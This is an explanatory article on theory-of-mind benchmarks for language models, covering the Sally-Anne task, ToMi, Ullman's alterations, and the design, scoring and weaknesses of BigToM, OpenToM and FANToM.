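# Theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models beyond the classic short stories

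## What theory-of-mind tests ask, and why the classic stories stopped being enough

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, knowledge and other mental states to others and to reason from them. Psychologists call the use of this ability mentalizing. People mentalize when they explain a joke to someone who came in late, or work out why a friend is waiting at the wrong café. Psychologists have long tested this ability in children with short acted-out stories, and computer scientists now use similar stories to test language models, the systems that generate text for chatbots such as ChatGPT. A theory-of-mind benchmark is a fixed set of such stories, with questions and correct answers, that researchers can use to compare models with each other or with people.

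### The Sally-Anne task and its control

The best-known of these stories took its familiar form in 1985, when Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith acted it out for children with dolls. One doll, Sally, has a basket, and the other, Anne, has a box. Sally hides a marble in the basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to the box. The children then had to say where Sally would look for her marble when she came back.

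The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the marble being moved. This is a false-belief task because a character's belief no longer matches the world, and the answer must follow the belief. Testers usually also ask where the marble is now and where it was at the beginning (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023, *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*). These questions let them distinguish a misunderstanding of Sally's belief from a failure to follow the plot.

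In the true-belief control, Sally stays and watches Anne move the marble, so her belief is correct and the right answer is the box. A respondent can pass this version just by reporting where the marble is, but doing the same in the false-belief story gives the wrong answer. Always naming the first hiding place passes the false-belief story but fails the control. To get both right other than by luck, the respondent has to take account of what Sally saw.

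Questions about belief can also be nested, and a question's order is the number of mental states in it. "Where is the marble?" is zeroth-order, "Where does Sally think the marble is?" is first-order, and "Where does Anne think Sally thinks the marble is?" is second-order. The first-order and second-order questions can have different answers. If Sally saw the move through the window and Anne did not notice her, Sally thinks the marble is in the box, but Anne thinks Sally still thinks it is in the basket. With an onlooker called Isabella, "Where does Isabella think Anne thinks Sally thinks the marble is?" is third-order. Questions of third order and above are called higher-order.

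Papers differ in how they count orders of theory of mind. He, Wu and colleagues (2023) count the characters' mental states in *HI-TOM*, a benchmark of beliefs about beliefs. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) also counts the speaker's own thought, so "I think you believe that she knows" is its example of a third-order statement.

### From dolls to text

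Researchers give such a test to a language model by writing out the scene, adding a question and usually a list of possible answers, and checking the model's choice against the correct one. The model's accuracy is the share of questions it gets right. With two options, guessing yields about 50%. Some researchers instead have the model complete a sentence such as "Sally will look for the marble in the" and measure the probability it assigns to each container. Others ask the model to write out its reasoning step by step before answering, which is called chain-of-thought.

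Describing a scene in writing changes the task slightly. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) points out that someone watching a scene chooses what to attend to, whereas everything in a text looks relevant because a writer chose to include it. For example, nobody watching a girl pick up a plastic bag would dwell on her being unable to taste what is inside, but a reader who is told this may suspect that it matters.

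Scripts were already generating Sally-Anne stories in bulk before 2019, but the stories were so formulaic that a model could learn the pattern. Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, built a less predictable dataset called ToMi. Their script picks a room, an object, two containers and two characters at random. Both characters enter the room, and the object is in one of the containers. Two or three events follow in shuffled order. One character moves the object, and the other leaves and may come back or appear in a different room. The script tracks each character's beliefs to determine the story's type, and discards surplus stories so that true-belief, false-belief and second-order false-belief stories are equally common. It also adds distractions, such as a third character who passes through or a remark that somebody hates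 the melon. The questions cover memory, reality, first-order belief and second-order belief. The current version has 5,994 questions, according to *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025).

ToMi became the main large test of its kind, but as people used it they found faults, including ambiguous stories. In one template, Oliver and Ethan are in the front yard, where an object lies in a basket. Ethan goes to the kitchen, and Oliver moves the object to another container. ToMi counts "basket" as the correct answer because Ethan last saw the object there. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023) tested this template on 20 people. When the story had a hat and a box, 80% gave ToMi's answer. When it had an apple and a pantry, only 20% did, probably because a pantry is normally in the kitchen, where Ethan now was. The researchers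 repaired the dataset by adding a sentence saying where each container is and correcting some second-order questions that had the wrong answer.

He and colleagues also counted only two containers per story on average, and the correct answer was always one of the last two or the only two, so a model might answer by position. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, searched eight popular benchmarks for simple patterns that give away the answers and found them in four, including ToMi. If a ToMi question contains "really" or "now", the last container is almost always right. If it mentions the "beginning", the first container is right 98% of the time. These two rules alone reach 75% accuracy over the whole dataset. They work best on questions about reality and memory, which don't involve anyone's belief, so the 75% is a reason to distrust ToMi's overall average more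 than results on its belief questions alone.

*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) also criticized the load on memory and the lack of control conditions. ToMi includes true-belief stories, but its script draws each story at random, so a false-belief story has no matching version that differs only in what the character saw. This makes it hard to tell what caused a particular mistake.

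Scores on ToMi have meanwhile reached the maximum. In 2023, *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on a two-choice version of the repaired dataset. GPT-4 got 25.5% of the false-belief questions right, far below chance, and 74.25% with chain-of-thought. By May 2026, the method in *UserHarness* (2026), which separates what each character observed from what is true before the model answers, had achieved a perfect score on ToMi.

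### Claims of emergence and Ullman's alterations

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models two kinds of classic story and concluded that theory of mind may have emerged in them spontaneously. He judged the best model at the time, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, to be level with nine-year-old children. In a later version of the study, GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Also in 2023, Bubeck and colleagues credited GPT-4 with "a very advanced theory of mind". Kosinski argued that either the models have theory of mind or the tests psychologists have used for decades do not measure it, and he took the view that the models have it.

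One of his stories tested unexpected contents. Sam finds a bag full of popcorn with a label that reads "chocolate". She cannot see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would believe the bag held chocolate. The other was a Sally-Anne story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would look in the basket.

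In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed small details in both stories so that the character should no longer hold the false belief, or asked about a character who never held it. GPT-3.5 kept answering as before. The table shows each wrong answer and the probability GPT-3.5 assigned to it.

| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's wrong answer | Probability |
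|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend Sam believes has told her it holds popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are a glass chest and a clear plastic box | John thinks the cat is in the chest, where he left it | 94% |
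| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around the room | John thinks the cat is on the basket | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks the cat is in the basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is in the basket | 99% |

Two crude rules, repeating the label and naming the place where the object started, reproduce every answer in the table and also solve the original stories. Kosinski's set could not show whether a model was using these rules because, as Shapira and colleagues observe, it contained only false-belief stories and no true-belief controls.

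Ullman thinks eight failures should outweigh a long run of successes, and compares the case to a machine that gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Averaging those results and crediting the machine with 99% of multiplication would be misleading, because the failure suggests that it memorised answers rather than learning the method.

But not all of these failures point to a missing theory of mind. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) altered the transparent-bag story step by step and found that models often missed the common-sense point that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Gandhi and colleagues reduced GPT-4's errors on such stories by adding a line saying that the character can see through the material. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people also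 did worse on the altered stories, though still much better than the models. These findings do not easily explain the answer about Mark, because that story involves no see-through plastic and Mark put the cat in the box himself.

Researchers disagree partly because they mean different things when they say a model "has" theory of mind. Hu and colleagues argue that some mean its answers match people's answers, while others mean it reaches them by the same kind of computation. Kosinski's results bear on the first meaning and Ullman's alterations probe the second, so GPT-3.5 could do well by the first standard and badly by the second.

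### Contamination and shortcuts

A model can score well on a test because the test items were in its training data. This problem, called contamination, is hard to rule out for stories that have circulated in print and online for years. According to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4's training data probably included the older theory-of-mind datasets. Hu and colleagues describe a variant they call "training away", in which a researcher publishes a story that a commercial model gets wrong, the developer updates the model on such examples, and the model then gets that story right with no change in how it handles others. Ullman expected this to happen with his own altered stories and apologised to future researchers in a footnote. New stories help against ordinary contamination, but they help against training away only until the next update, so Hu and colleagues recommend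 testing open models, which stay fixed once released.

Models can also use shortcuts on new stories. A shortcut is a surface cue or simple rule that gives the right answer without tracking beliefs. In an experiment for *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, a version of GPT-3 trained on 6,000 ToMi examples reached 98.5% on ToMi, but it had largely learned the structure of ToMi's stories. When the researchers rearranged the stories using the same types of action, its score dropped to 51% with two false-belief episodes in a row, 68% with three active characters, and 32% when the object moved several times among four containers.

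Some shortcuts come from general knowledge rather than the dataset. Hu and colleagues imagine a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. When asked where Anne will look for it, a model might answer "the kitchen" simply because forks are usually kept there.

### What a valid test requires

Psychologists had found similar weaknesses in their tests for people. Quesque and Rossetti (2020) reviewed the classic tests in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* and concluded that most do not require the participant to represent another person's mental state. They proposed two criteria, which Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) adopted for language models in *FANTOM*.

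One criterion, "non-merging", requires the respondent's own view to differ from the character's. If two people both believe the TV remote is on the sofa, and one says the other thinks it is there, the speaker may only be reporting their own belief. The other criterion, "mentalizing", requires that no simpler process could explain success. Someone who sees a person laughing and answers "joy" may only have recognised an expression.

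A language model reads the whole story, so Kim and colleagues treat it as an all-knowing observer. It therefore has information that any character who missed something lacks. Every false-belief story contains this kind of difference, called an information asymmetry, so the classic stories meet the non-merging criterion. They don't meet the mentalizing criterion, because a model can answer correctly through a simpler process, by repeating the label or naming the first container.

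Newer benchmarks try to prevent such shortcuts in different ways. BigToM and OpenToM use a language model to write more natural stories from a causal plan. FANToM replaces stories with conversations that people leave and rejoin, and Hi-ToM tests beliefs up to the fourth order.

A test could satisfy both criteria and still measure something other than theory of mind in general. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named for, and part of the evidence for it is agreement with other tests of the same ability. Human theory-of-mind tests often don't agree with each other. Gernsbacher and Yergeau, who criticize how psychologists have used these tests with autistic people, conclude that this lack of agreement "undermines the core construct validity of theory of mind". The blog post *Is there really no Theory of Mind deficit in autism?* replies that the tests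 require quite different things, such as reading emotion from a pair of eyes or spotting a social blunder, so weak agreement between them is not very surprising.

A valid test should also measure theory of mind separately from other abilities. Navarro (2022), in *What is theory of mind?*, cites research suggesting that theory-of-mind tasks do not measure a single ability and may be related to general cognitive ability. Testing language models raises a similar concern about what Hu and colleagues call auxiliary demands. For example, a long story with many characters tests memory for the plot as well as understanding of the characters' beliefs, and a model may fail because it lacks either one.

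Finally, a test should have predictive validity, meaning that its scores forecast performance in the situations that matter. For example, a language model might share a task with a partner who has missed a change of plan and needs to hear about it. ToMi would have predictive validity here if the models that scored higher on it were also the ones that told the partner. ToMi scores alone cannot show this, because models taking the test only answer questions about characters and never interact with them.

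## Stories written by a language model from a causal plan: BigToM and OpenToM

ToMi's script can generate thousands of stories, but in all of them somebody moves an object from one container to another. Gandhi and colleagues wanted more varied stories with the same control over who knows what. For BigToM, they planned the plot themselves and had GPT-4 write the sentences. A year later, *OpenToM* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 in a similar way to write longer stories about people with likes, dislikes and motives.

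### How BigToM builds a story

Gandhi and colleagues began with a "causal template", which lists the elements of a false-belief story and which element causes which. What a person perceives causes a belief, and the belief and the person's desires together cause an action. In their running example, Noor is a barista making a cappuccino for a customer who asked for oat milk. She fills a pitcher with oat milk, so she believes it contains oat milk. A coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk. The template branches on whether Noor sees the swap. If she does, she believes the pitcher contains almond milk and acts on that. If she doesn't, she still believes it contains oat milk and uses the milk.

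In the second stage GPT-4 filled in the template. The researchers showed it three finished stories and asked for new ones, with exactly one sentence per element. Where the template branches, GPT-4 wrote one sentence in which the character notices the event and one in which she does not, with an action for each. It also wrote the questions, the answers and an irrelevant event, such as a musician starting to play. The researchers had first tried GPT-3.5 and a related model, which kept making common-sense errors even when told to check and revise their own work. GPT-4 broke the template's structure in 2–3% of cases, and the researchers discarded those.

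The third stage assembles test items by choosing which sentences to include. Each template yields 25 conditions, so 200 templates give 5,000 items. Twenty-four come from crossing four choices: which of three inferences the question tests, whether the belief is true or false, whether the story states the character's initial belief outright, and whether the story uses the event that changes the situation or the irrelevant one. The remaining condition stops before the event and only checks whether the model can identify why Noor believes there is oat milk in the pitcher.

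This gives BigToM the matched pairs that ToMi lacks. A false-belief story and its true-belief control can be identical except for the sentence about what Noor saw. The stories also vary much more than ToMi's. GPT-4 sorted the 200 templates and counted 154 kinds of thing that change, such as water levels, temperatures and the tuning of instruments, and 76 causes of change, such as monkeys, fog and power surges.

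### Reasoning forwards and backwards

Forward belief is the simplest of the three inferences. The model is given a story that includes whether Noor saw the swap, and it has to infer what she now believes is in the pitcher. This means estimating P(belief | percept), the probability of a belief given what she perceived.

In forward action, the story again says what she saw, but the question is what she will do. The model has to work out her belief on the way:

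P(action | percept, desire) = Σ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief | percept)

The sum runs over the beliefs she might hold.

In backward belief items, the reader must instead infer what a character believes from what she does next, without being told whether she saw the event. For example, a pearl diver called Mei spots a promising oyster. An octopus opens it, revealing that it is empty, and swims away. Mei then dives down to collect the oyster. She would hardly do that if she knew it was empty, so she must still believe it contains a pearl.

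The formula that Gandhi and colleagues print for this inference sums over the character's belief as well, which removes the very thing the question is about. What the reader needs is the posterior probability, meaning the probability of each belief once the action is known:

P(belief | action, desire) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × Σ P(belief | saw) × P(saw)

The sum covers two possibilities, that she saw the change and that she did not. The sign ∝ means the results for the two beliefs still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

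An example with illustrative numbers shows how much a reader's judgment of Noor's belief depends on her action. Suppose the reader thinks Noor is equally likely to have seen the swap or missed it. If she saw it, she believes the pitcher contains almond milk; if not, she believes it contains oat milk. The reader therefore gives each belief a probability of 0.5 before learning what she did.

| What Noor does | Probability if she believes it is oat milk | Probability if she believes it is almond milk | Resulting probability that she believes it is oat milk |
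|---|---|---|---|
| Steams the milk for the customer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Picks up the pitcher | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Wipes the counter | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

In the first row, oat milk gets 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and almond milk gets 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the probability for oat milk is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90. Picking up the pitcher is weaker evidence, because Noor might be about to use the milk or to pour it away. Wiping the counter gives no evidence, so the reader can only guess whether she saw the swap.

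When the action is weak evidence, small hints elsewhere in the story matter more. The researchers told GPT-4 not to mention the character in the sentence about the event. In Noor's story it did so anyway: the coworker swaps the milk while Noor is busy with another task. If that hint lowers the chance that she saw the swap to 0.2, picking up the pitcher now makes it 0.86 probable that she believes it is oat milk. (The same phrase makes the forward true-belief version slightly odd, since the next sentence says that Noor sees the swap.)

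### Ratings, scoring and GPT-4's results

Two of the researchers checked 100 templates in all 25 conditions. One judged that 92% followed the assigned structure and the other 96%, and their average ratings for how well the templates tested the intended ability were 4.33 and 4.35 out of 5. The researchers also asked 200 online participants to rate how understandable, coherent and unambiguous the items were. BigToM's items scored 1.15 points higher on average than items from SocialIQa, a large set of social questions written by crowdworkers, and 0.26 points higher than items written by researchers, including Kosinski's and Ullman's. But the participants rated only forward-belief items, not the backward-belief items, in which a vaguely worded action can leave a question without a clear answer.

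A model that overlooks the swap will get the false-belief question right. Gandhi and colleagues therefore count a false-belief answer only if the model also gets the matching true-belief question right. This is a joint score, which gives credit only when the model answers every question in a linked set correctly. With two questions and two options each, random guessing scores 25% on average.

GPT-3.5's results show why the rule is needed. On forward-belief stories that stated the initial belief, it got 95% of the false-belief questions right but only 35% of the true-belief ones, for a joint score of 31%. It mostly repeated the initial belief the story had stated.

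GPT-4 did much better in 2023. The table gives its scores when it answered directly, with no worked example. The first number in each cell is for stories that don't state the initial belief, and the second is for stories that do.

| Inference | True belief | False belief | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward belief | 99% / 91% | 98% / 99% | 97% / 90% |
| Forward action | 98% / 98% | 81% / 92% | 79% / 90% |
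| Backward belief | 86% / 62% | 53% / 77% | 40% / 40% |

Telling GPT-4 what Noor believed at first saved it a step but didn't improve its joint score on backward belief, which stayed at 40%. It mainly pushed the answers towards that initial belief, so GPT-4 got more of the false-belief questions right and fewer of the true-belief ones.

Gandhi and colleagues also tested 20 people on the stories that state the initial belief. On backward belief, people answered 82% of the true-belief questions and 72% of the false-belief questions correctly. The researchers attribute the errors to unavoidable uncertainty about whether the character had found out. GPT-4's comparable scores were 62% and 77%, worse than people on true beliefs and slightly better on false ones. The human scores imply a joint score between 54% and 72%, depending on how often the errors fell on the same stories, so GPT-4's joint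 score of 40% was still below the human range.

Giving GPT-4 one worked example with its reasoning written out raised its joint score on backward belief to 58% when the story omitted the initial belief and 65% when the story stated it. The researchers are cautious about this gain because a model can answer most of the questions by copying the example's pattern. The human participants had also seen an example, but not one that showed them how to reason.

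### The circularity objection

GPT-4 wrote the BigToM stories and was then tested on them, which looks circular. A model might do well on stories just because it wrote them. An error in how it represents people could also appear in both the story and the answer.

Gandhi and colleagues reply that writing a story and answering a question about it require different inferences. When GPT-4 writes the story, it already has what Noor saw and believes, and only has to generate a fitting action. For a backward-belief question, it has the action and must infer the belief. GPT-4's score of 40% on stories it wrote itself suggests that inferring the belief is harder for it.

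As a further check, they had Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, fill in 30 templates, which gave 750 new items. GPT-4 got 85.8% right on Claude 2's items and 86.1% on a sample of its own. Claude 2 got 67.5% right on its own items and 70.8% on GPT-4's. Neither model did much better on items it had written, and a statistical test found no significant link between which model wrote an item and which model answered it correctly. A sample of 30 templates might be too small to detect a slight advantage, but a large one looks unlikely.

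The check does not catch mistakes in the answer key. In both benchmarks the correct answer comes from the template, so when a sentence is badly written, every model is scored against a wrong or doubtful answer. One item printed with BigToM is about Azola, a teacher expecting a book. The wind blows the package off her doorstep, and a neighbour replaces it with one that contains a scarf. Azola then retrieves the original package with the book. The question is whether she believes "the package" contains the book or a scarf. BigToM's answer is the scarf, presumably because fetching the original shows that she noticed the exchange. But the package she now has contains the book, so a reader could reasonably give that answer instead.

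Gandhi and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the items contain errors of common sense. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) found more problems than that in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*. After coming across incoherent stories and wrong answers, they drew 600 items at random and had 510 people answer them afresh. More than 90% of the people agreed on the answer for only 249 items. The other 351 are not all faulty, since people may disagree about a well-written story that leaves the belief open. But scoring every answer as simply right or wrong assumes that even the faulty and ambiguous items have a settled answer.

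### Is BigToM saturated?

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Whether BigToM is saturated depends on which items are included. *AutoToM* (2025) reports scores of 82.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 86.9% for its own method, which builds a probabilistic model of the character's mind. On the 249 items that Kim and colleagues kept, GPT-4o scored 98%, and every other model they tested without extra prompting scored between 93.6% and 99.2%.

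The cleaned set probably leaves out many of BigToM's harder questions. People answer only 72–82% of backward-belief questions correctly, so many of those questions would fail a 90% agreement test. Most of the remaining items are likely to be the easier forward questions and controls.

*Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, October 2026) reports newer scores, broken down by type of question. The scores are based on 1,200 items, covering 24 conditions from each of 50 templates. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, an inexpensive model run at low reasoning effort, scored 85.1% overall, with 96.2% on the controls, 92% on forward action and 65% on the belief questions.

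Half of the 1,200 items are controls, which are easy and raise the average score. They require little reasoning about beliefs. In one control, a baker preheats an oven and then listens to a street musician. The question is whether he believes that the oven is hot or that a power outage has cooled it. The story mentions no outage, so a model can reject the wrong answer without considering what the baker knows.

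The 65% is an average of forward and backward belief scores, weighted equally, so a model that got every forward question right could reach it with only 30% on the backward ones. *Simulated Annealing Enhances Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tested small models that were close to the maximum on forward questions when they answered directly. On backward belief, though, they got 57.5–86% of the true-belief questions right but only 40–46.5% of the false-belief ones, which is below chance.

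So a score of 82–86% does not mean that models have reached the human level. People averaged 77% on backward belief, but if they got every control and forward question right, they would still average about 96% over the 24 conditions. The overall average is no longer informative, though, because in the October 2026 comparison a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 86.9%, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Luna. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) left BigToM out of their tests because earlier work had reported it as nearly saturated. Near-saturation is a good reason to drop the forward questions and the controls.

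Models could still score higher on the backward questions, but a higher score would be hard to interpret while people disagree about the answers. Comparing the model's probabilities with people's choices would make more sense. If 70% of readers think Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, a model that gives this belief a probability of about 0.7 matches how readers interpret the story. The current scoring doesn't distinguish it from a model that gives the belief a probability of 1.

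### OpenToM: characters with reasons

In the Sally-Anne story, Anne is given no reason for moving the marble. Xu and colleagues objected that people in real life have reasons for what they do, and that a test whose characters lack reasons cannot include questions about how one person feels about another's action. Each OpenToM story has two main characters: a mover, who moves an object, and an observer, who may or may not see it happen.

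In one story, the object is a rubber duck. Sam loves it, but Amy thinks he hates it. Both notice it in a bucket. Amy is considerate and wants to spare Sam the sight of the duck, so she puts it in her backpack. She does not realise Sam is watching.

For each plot, a script picks who likes the object, what the mover thinks the observer likes, and which of three personality traits the mover has. A considerate mover tries to please the observer, an inconsiderate mover acts on her own taste, and a "negativistic" mover tries to annoy the observer. GPT-3.5 proposes three actions the mover might take, with a reason for each, and picks the one that best suits the trait. The researchers use this to draft a three-paragraph plot, which GPT-3.5 turns into a story of about 200 words. The plot always states whether the observer saw the move, but the instructions forbid describing how the observer feels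 about it. Human editors then looked for words that gave answers away, such as "gratitude" or "out of reach", and rewrote 17.8% of the drafts.

OpenToM has 696 narratives. GPT-3.5 wrote 596 of them, and GPT-4-Turbo wrote 100 longer versions, about two and a half times the length. Each comes with 23 questions, which cover first-order and, except for attitude, second-order beliefs:

- Four coarse location questions: does Sam think the duck is still where it was at the start?
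- Six fine location questions: where exactly does Sam think the duck is?
- Twelve multi-hop questions, which need an extra step of reasoning. Some are about whether a character thinks a container has become fuller or emptier, and others about whether the object has become easier or harder for a character to get at.
- One attitude question: how would Sam feel about what Amy did, assuming he saw it?

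To answer the multi-hop questions, a model has to work out what follows from Sam seeing the duck go into the backpack. From his point of view, the backpack is fuller. The duck is also harder for him to get at, even if the backpack is within reach, because people do not normally go through a friend's bag without asking. The model therefore has to know this social norm as well as what Sam saw.

### What the reader knows and the observer does not

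The correct answer to the attitude question is negative, because Sam sees only that Amy has taken away something he loves. Readers may be tempted to answer that he would be pleased because they know that Amy is considerate and means well.

Xu and colleagues describe this with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a probability that depends on its causes. Amy's own taste, her personality and sometimes the observer's taste lead to her intention, and her intention leads to her action. Only two arrows point to Sam's attitude, one from Amy's action and one from Sam's own taste. The right answer is the attitude with the highest value of

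P(attitude | do(action), Sam's preference)

The notation do(action), from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means taking the action as given, without reasoning back to what caused it. Amy's intention and personality do not appear in the formula because Sam cannot see them. They are false cues available to the reader.

If considerate movers always did welcome things, a model could match "considerate" with "pleased" without reasoning about Sam's preferences. To prevent this, the script randomly makes the mover wrong about what the observer likes, so Amy's kindness leads her to do something that Sam dislikes. An inconsiderate mover's action can also suit the observer if the two happen to share a taste. In one plot, Mason and Samuel both hate grapes, so Samuel would have no reason to complain when Mason selfishly gets rid of them by taking them to a neighbour's house.

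The cues still misled the models. With the standard prompt, whenever GPT-4-Turbo mistook a positive attitude for a negative one, the mover was inconsiderate or negativistic. When it mistook a neutral attitude for a negative one, the mover had one of these traits in 80% of cases. The 80% is weaker evidence than it seems, because these are two of the three possible traits, so about 67% of movers would have one of them by chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the errors on positive attitudes.

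Sam is also simpler in the network than most people are. Someone who watched a friend put his favourite toy in her bag would probably wonder why, and might guess that she had misunderstood him. The formula omits such reasoning, so the correct answer assumes that Sam does not reason about what Amy thinks or wants. Xu and colleagues chose this simplification because the possible guesses about a mover's motive are endless. Their annotators mostly agreed about attitudes, which suggests that the simplification does not often change the answer.

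### OpenToM results

Xu and colleagues report macro-averaged F1, a score between 0 and 1. For each possible answer, F1 combines the share of cases with that answer that the model found and how often the model was right when it gave that answer. The macro average is the mean of these scores over all the answers, so a model gains little by always choosing the most common one. The scores below are from December 2023 and January 2024. The last column is for Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, after the researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further) on OpenToM questions.

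| Question | Human agreement | GPT-4-Turbo | Fine-tuned Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse location, first-order | 0.990 | 0.643 | 0.978 |
| Coarse location, second-order | 0.993 | 0.442 | 0.749 |
| Fine location, first-order | 0.990 | 0.507 | 0.600 |
| Fine location, second-order | 0.993 | 0.269 | 0.495 |
| Multi-hop, first-order | 0.855 | 0.658 | 0.936 |
| Multi-hop, second-order | 0.770 | 0.637 | 0.784 |
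| Attitude | 0.862 | 0.544 | 0.547 |

GPT-4-Turbo did worse on the observer's beliefs than its coarse location scores suggest. Its first-order score was 0.464 higher for questions about the mover than for questions about the observer. Only the observer can have a false belief about where the object is. The mover always knows where she put it, so a model can answer questions about her belief by reporting the object's actual location.

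Fine-tuning brought Llama 2 almost to the human level on first-order coarse location, but its fine location score reached only 0.600. The gap is surprising because a model that knows Sam saw the duck being moved should also be able to say where he thinks it is. It arises partly because a place can have several correct names. The duck goes from the front yard to the living room and also from a bucket to a backpack, and "the living room" does not match "backpack" in the answer key. Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4-Turbo's first-order coarse score from 0.643 to 0.942 but lowered its fine score from 0.507 to 0.450. If the model had been losing track of what people saw, both scores should have improved. Models also contradicted themselves, for example by answering that a character thinks the object is where it started and then naming a different place.

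On multi-hop questions the fine-tuned model scored higher than the human figure, 0.936 against 0.855 for first-order beliefs. This does not make it better than people at the task, because the human figure measures how well three annotators agreed with each other on a sample of 100 stories, while the model's score measures how well it matched the answer key. For questions about fullness, the key follows a fixed rule: if the character knows about the move, the container that received the object is fuller and the one that lost it is emptier; if not, the answer is that nothing has changed. A model can learn this rule from many examples and apply it without fail, while two people may disagree about whether a pair of slippers makes a coffee table "more full". The researchers also appear to have divided the questions, rather than the stories, between training and testing, so the model may have seen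 some of the test stories during training.

The same training barely helped with attitude questions. The fine-tuned model scored 0.547 on them, almost the same as GPT-4-Turbo without any training on OpenToM, even though the researchers had repeated these questions to give them extra weight.

OpenToM is still hard for more recent models. In 2026, Chung and colleagues tested models on 149 of its shorter stories, leaving out the fine location questions and requiring the models to answer without writing out any reasoning. GPT-5.6 Luna, again at low effort, got 57.6% right, and the GPT-3.5 version from 2023 got 61.8%. These figures are accuracies, so they cannot be compared directly with the F1 scores in the table.

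The same study tested Jev, a model that picks an answer and reports a probability for it instead of writing text. When Jev gave its answer a probability of at least 90%, it was wrong 4.5% of the time on BigToM and 29% of the time on OpenToM. Jev may have made so many confident errors on OpenToM because it followed misleading cues, such as a character's personality. It may also have read some stories in a reasonable way that the answer key does not allow, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

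### What each method controls

BigToM's matched pairs make it easier to explain a single wrong answer, because the two stories in a pair differ by only one sentence. A model might, for example, get Noor's belief right when she sees the swap and wrong when she does not. OpenToM draws each plot separately, so two stories can differ at once in the characters' tastes, the mover's personality, her mistaken idea of the observer and the wording. Its safeguards ensure that, across the whole set, a kind mover does not reliably mean a happy observer. They can show that a model relies on personality in general, but seldom why it got a particular question wrong.

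BigToM's pairs allow a different shortcut. In forward questions, a sentence in the story states whether the character notices the event. A model could look for the word "not", choose the original state if the word appears and the new state otherwise, and pass both the false-belief story and its true-belief control. The joint score would not expose this rule. The backward questions block it by leaving that sentence out, but they are the ones whose answers people dispute. OpenToM's location questions have a similar weakness, because its plots also state whether the observer witnessed the move.

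Gandhi and colleagues generated all of BigToM automatically and checked a sample afterwards, which made it easy to produce 5,000 items but let through stories like Azola's. For OpenToM, Xu and colleagues instead had people revise the drafts and supply the answers on coarse location, accessibility and attitude. This probably removed some mistakes, but it also made the answer key depend on the judgement of a small group of computer science graduate students. Their shared sense of what is acceptable, such as whether one may look in a friend's backpack, became part of the test.

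Both benchmarks keep the characters' minds simple. In BigToM, Noor has one belief that matters, about what is in the pitcher, and one event that may change it. OpenToM adds tastes and motives, but its stories still end right after a single move. In *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, Chen, Cova and colleagues (2026) criticise work on theory of mind in language models for treating beliefs as separate and fixed in this way. Their example is someone deciding whether to flee a wildfire, based on beliefs about the danger to their home, themselves and others. Each new report can change several of these beliefs, and one belief can strengthen or weaken another before the person decides to leave.

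## Conversations that people leave and rejoin: FANToM

Most BigToM and OpenToM stories contain a sentence stating whether a character saw the change. Kim and colleagues wanted a test without such sentences, so in 2023 they built FANToM from conversations. People in conversation rarely say what an absent person doesn't know, so the reader has to work it out from who was there when something came up.

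### What narrators give away

A narrator's choice of what to include can leave clues, which Kim and colleagues call reporting bias. In their example, the narrator says that Carlos did not see what happened and so does not know where the apple is. A model can read Carlos's ignorance directly from that sentence and hardly needs to infer it.

Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, tested how much such a sentence helps. They used ToMi stories with a record of who perceived each event. Wherever a character had missed an event, they put the character's name and the words "does not know that" in front of the event's description. With this change, models did much better on the false-belief questions, and their scores on the true-belief controls did not fall.

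Models can also write the missing sentence themselves. When Jeon and Lee told GPT-3.5 to work out what a character knows and does not know before answering, it got 58.1% of FANToM's false-belief questions right. It got 49.1% with ordinary chain-of-thought and 10.8% when it answered directly.

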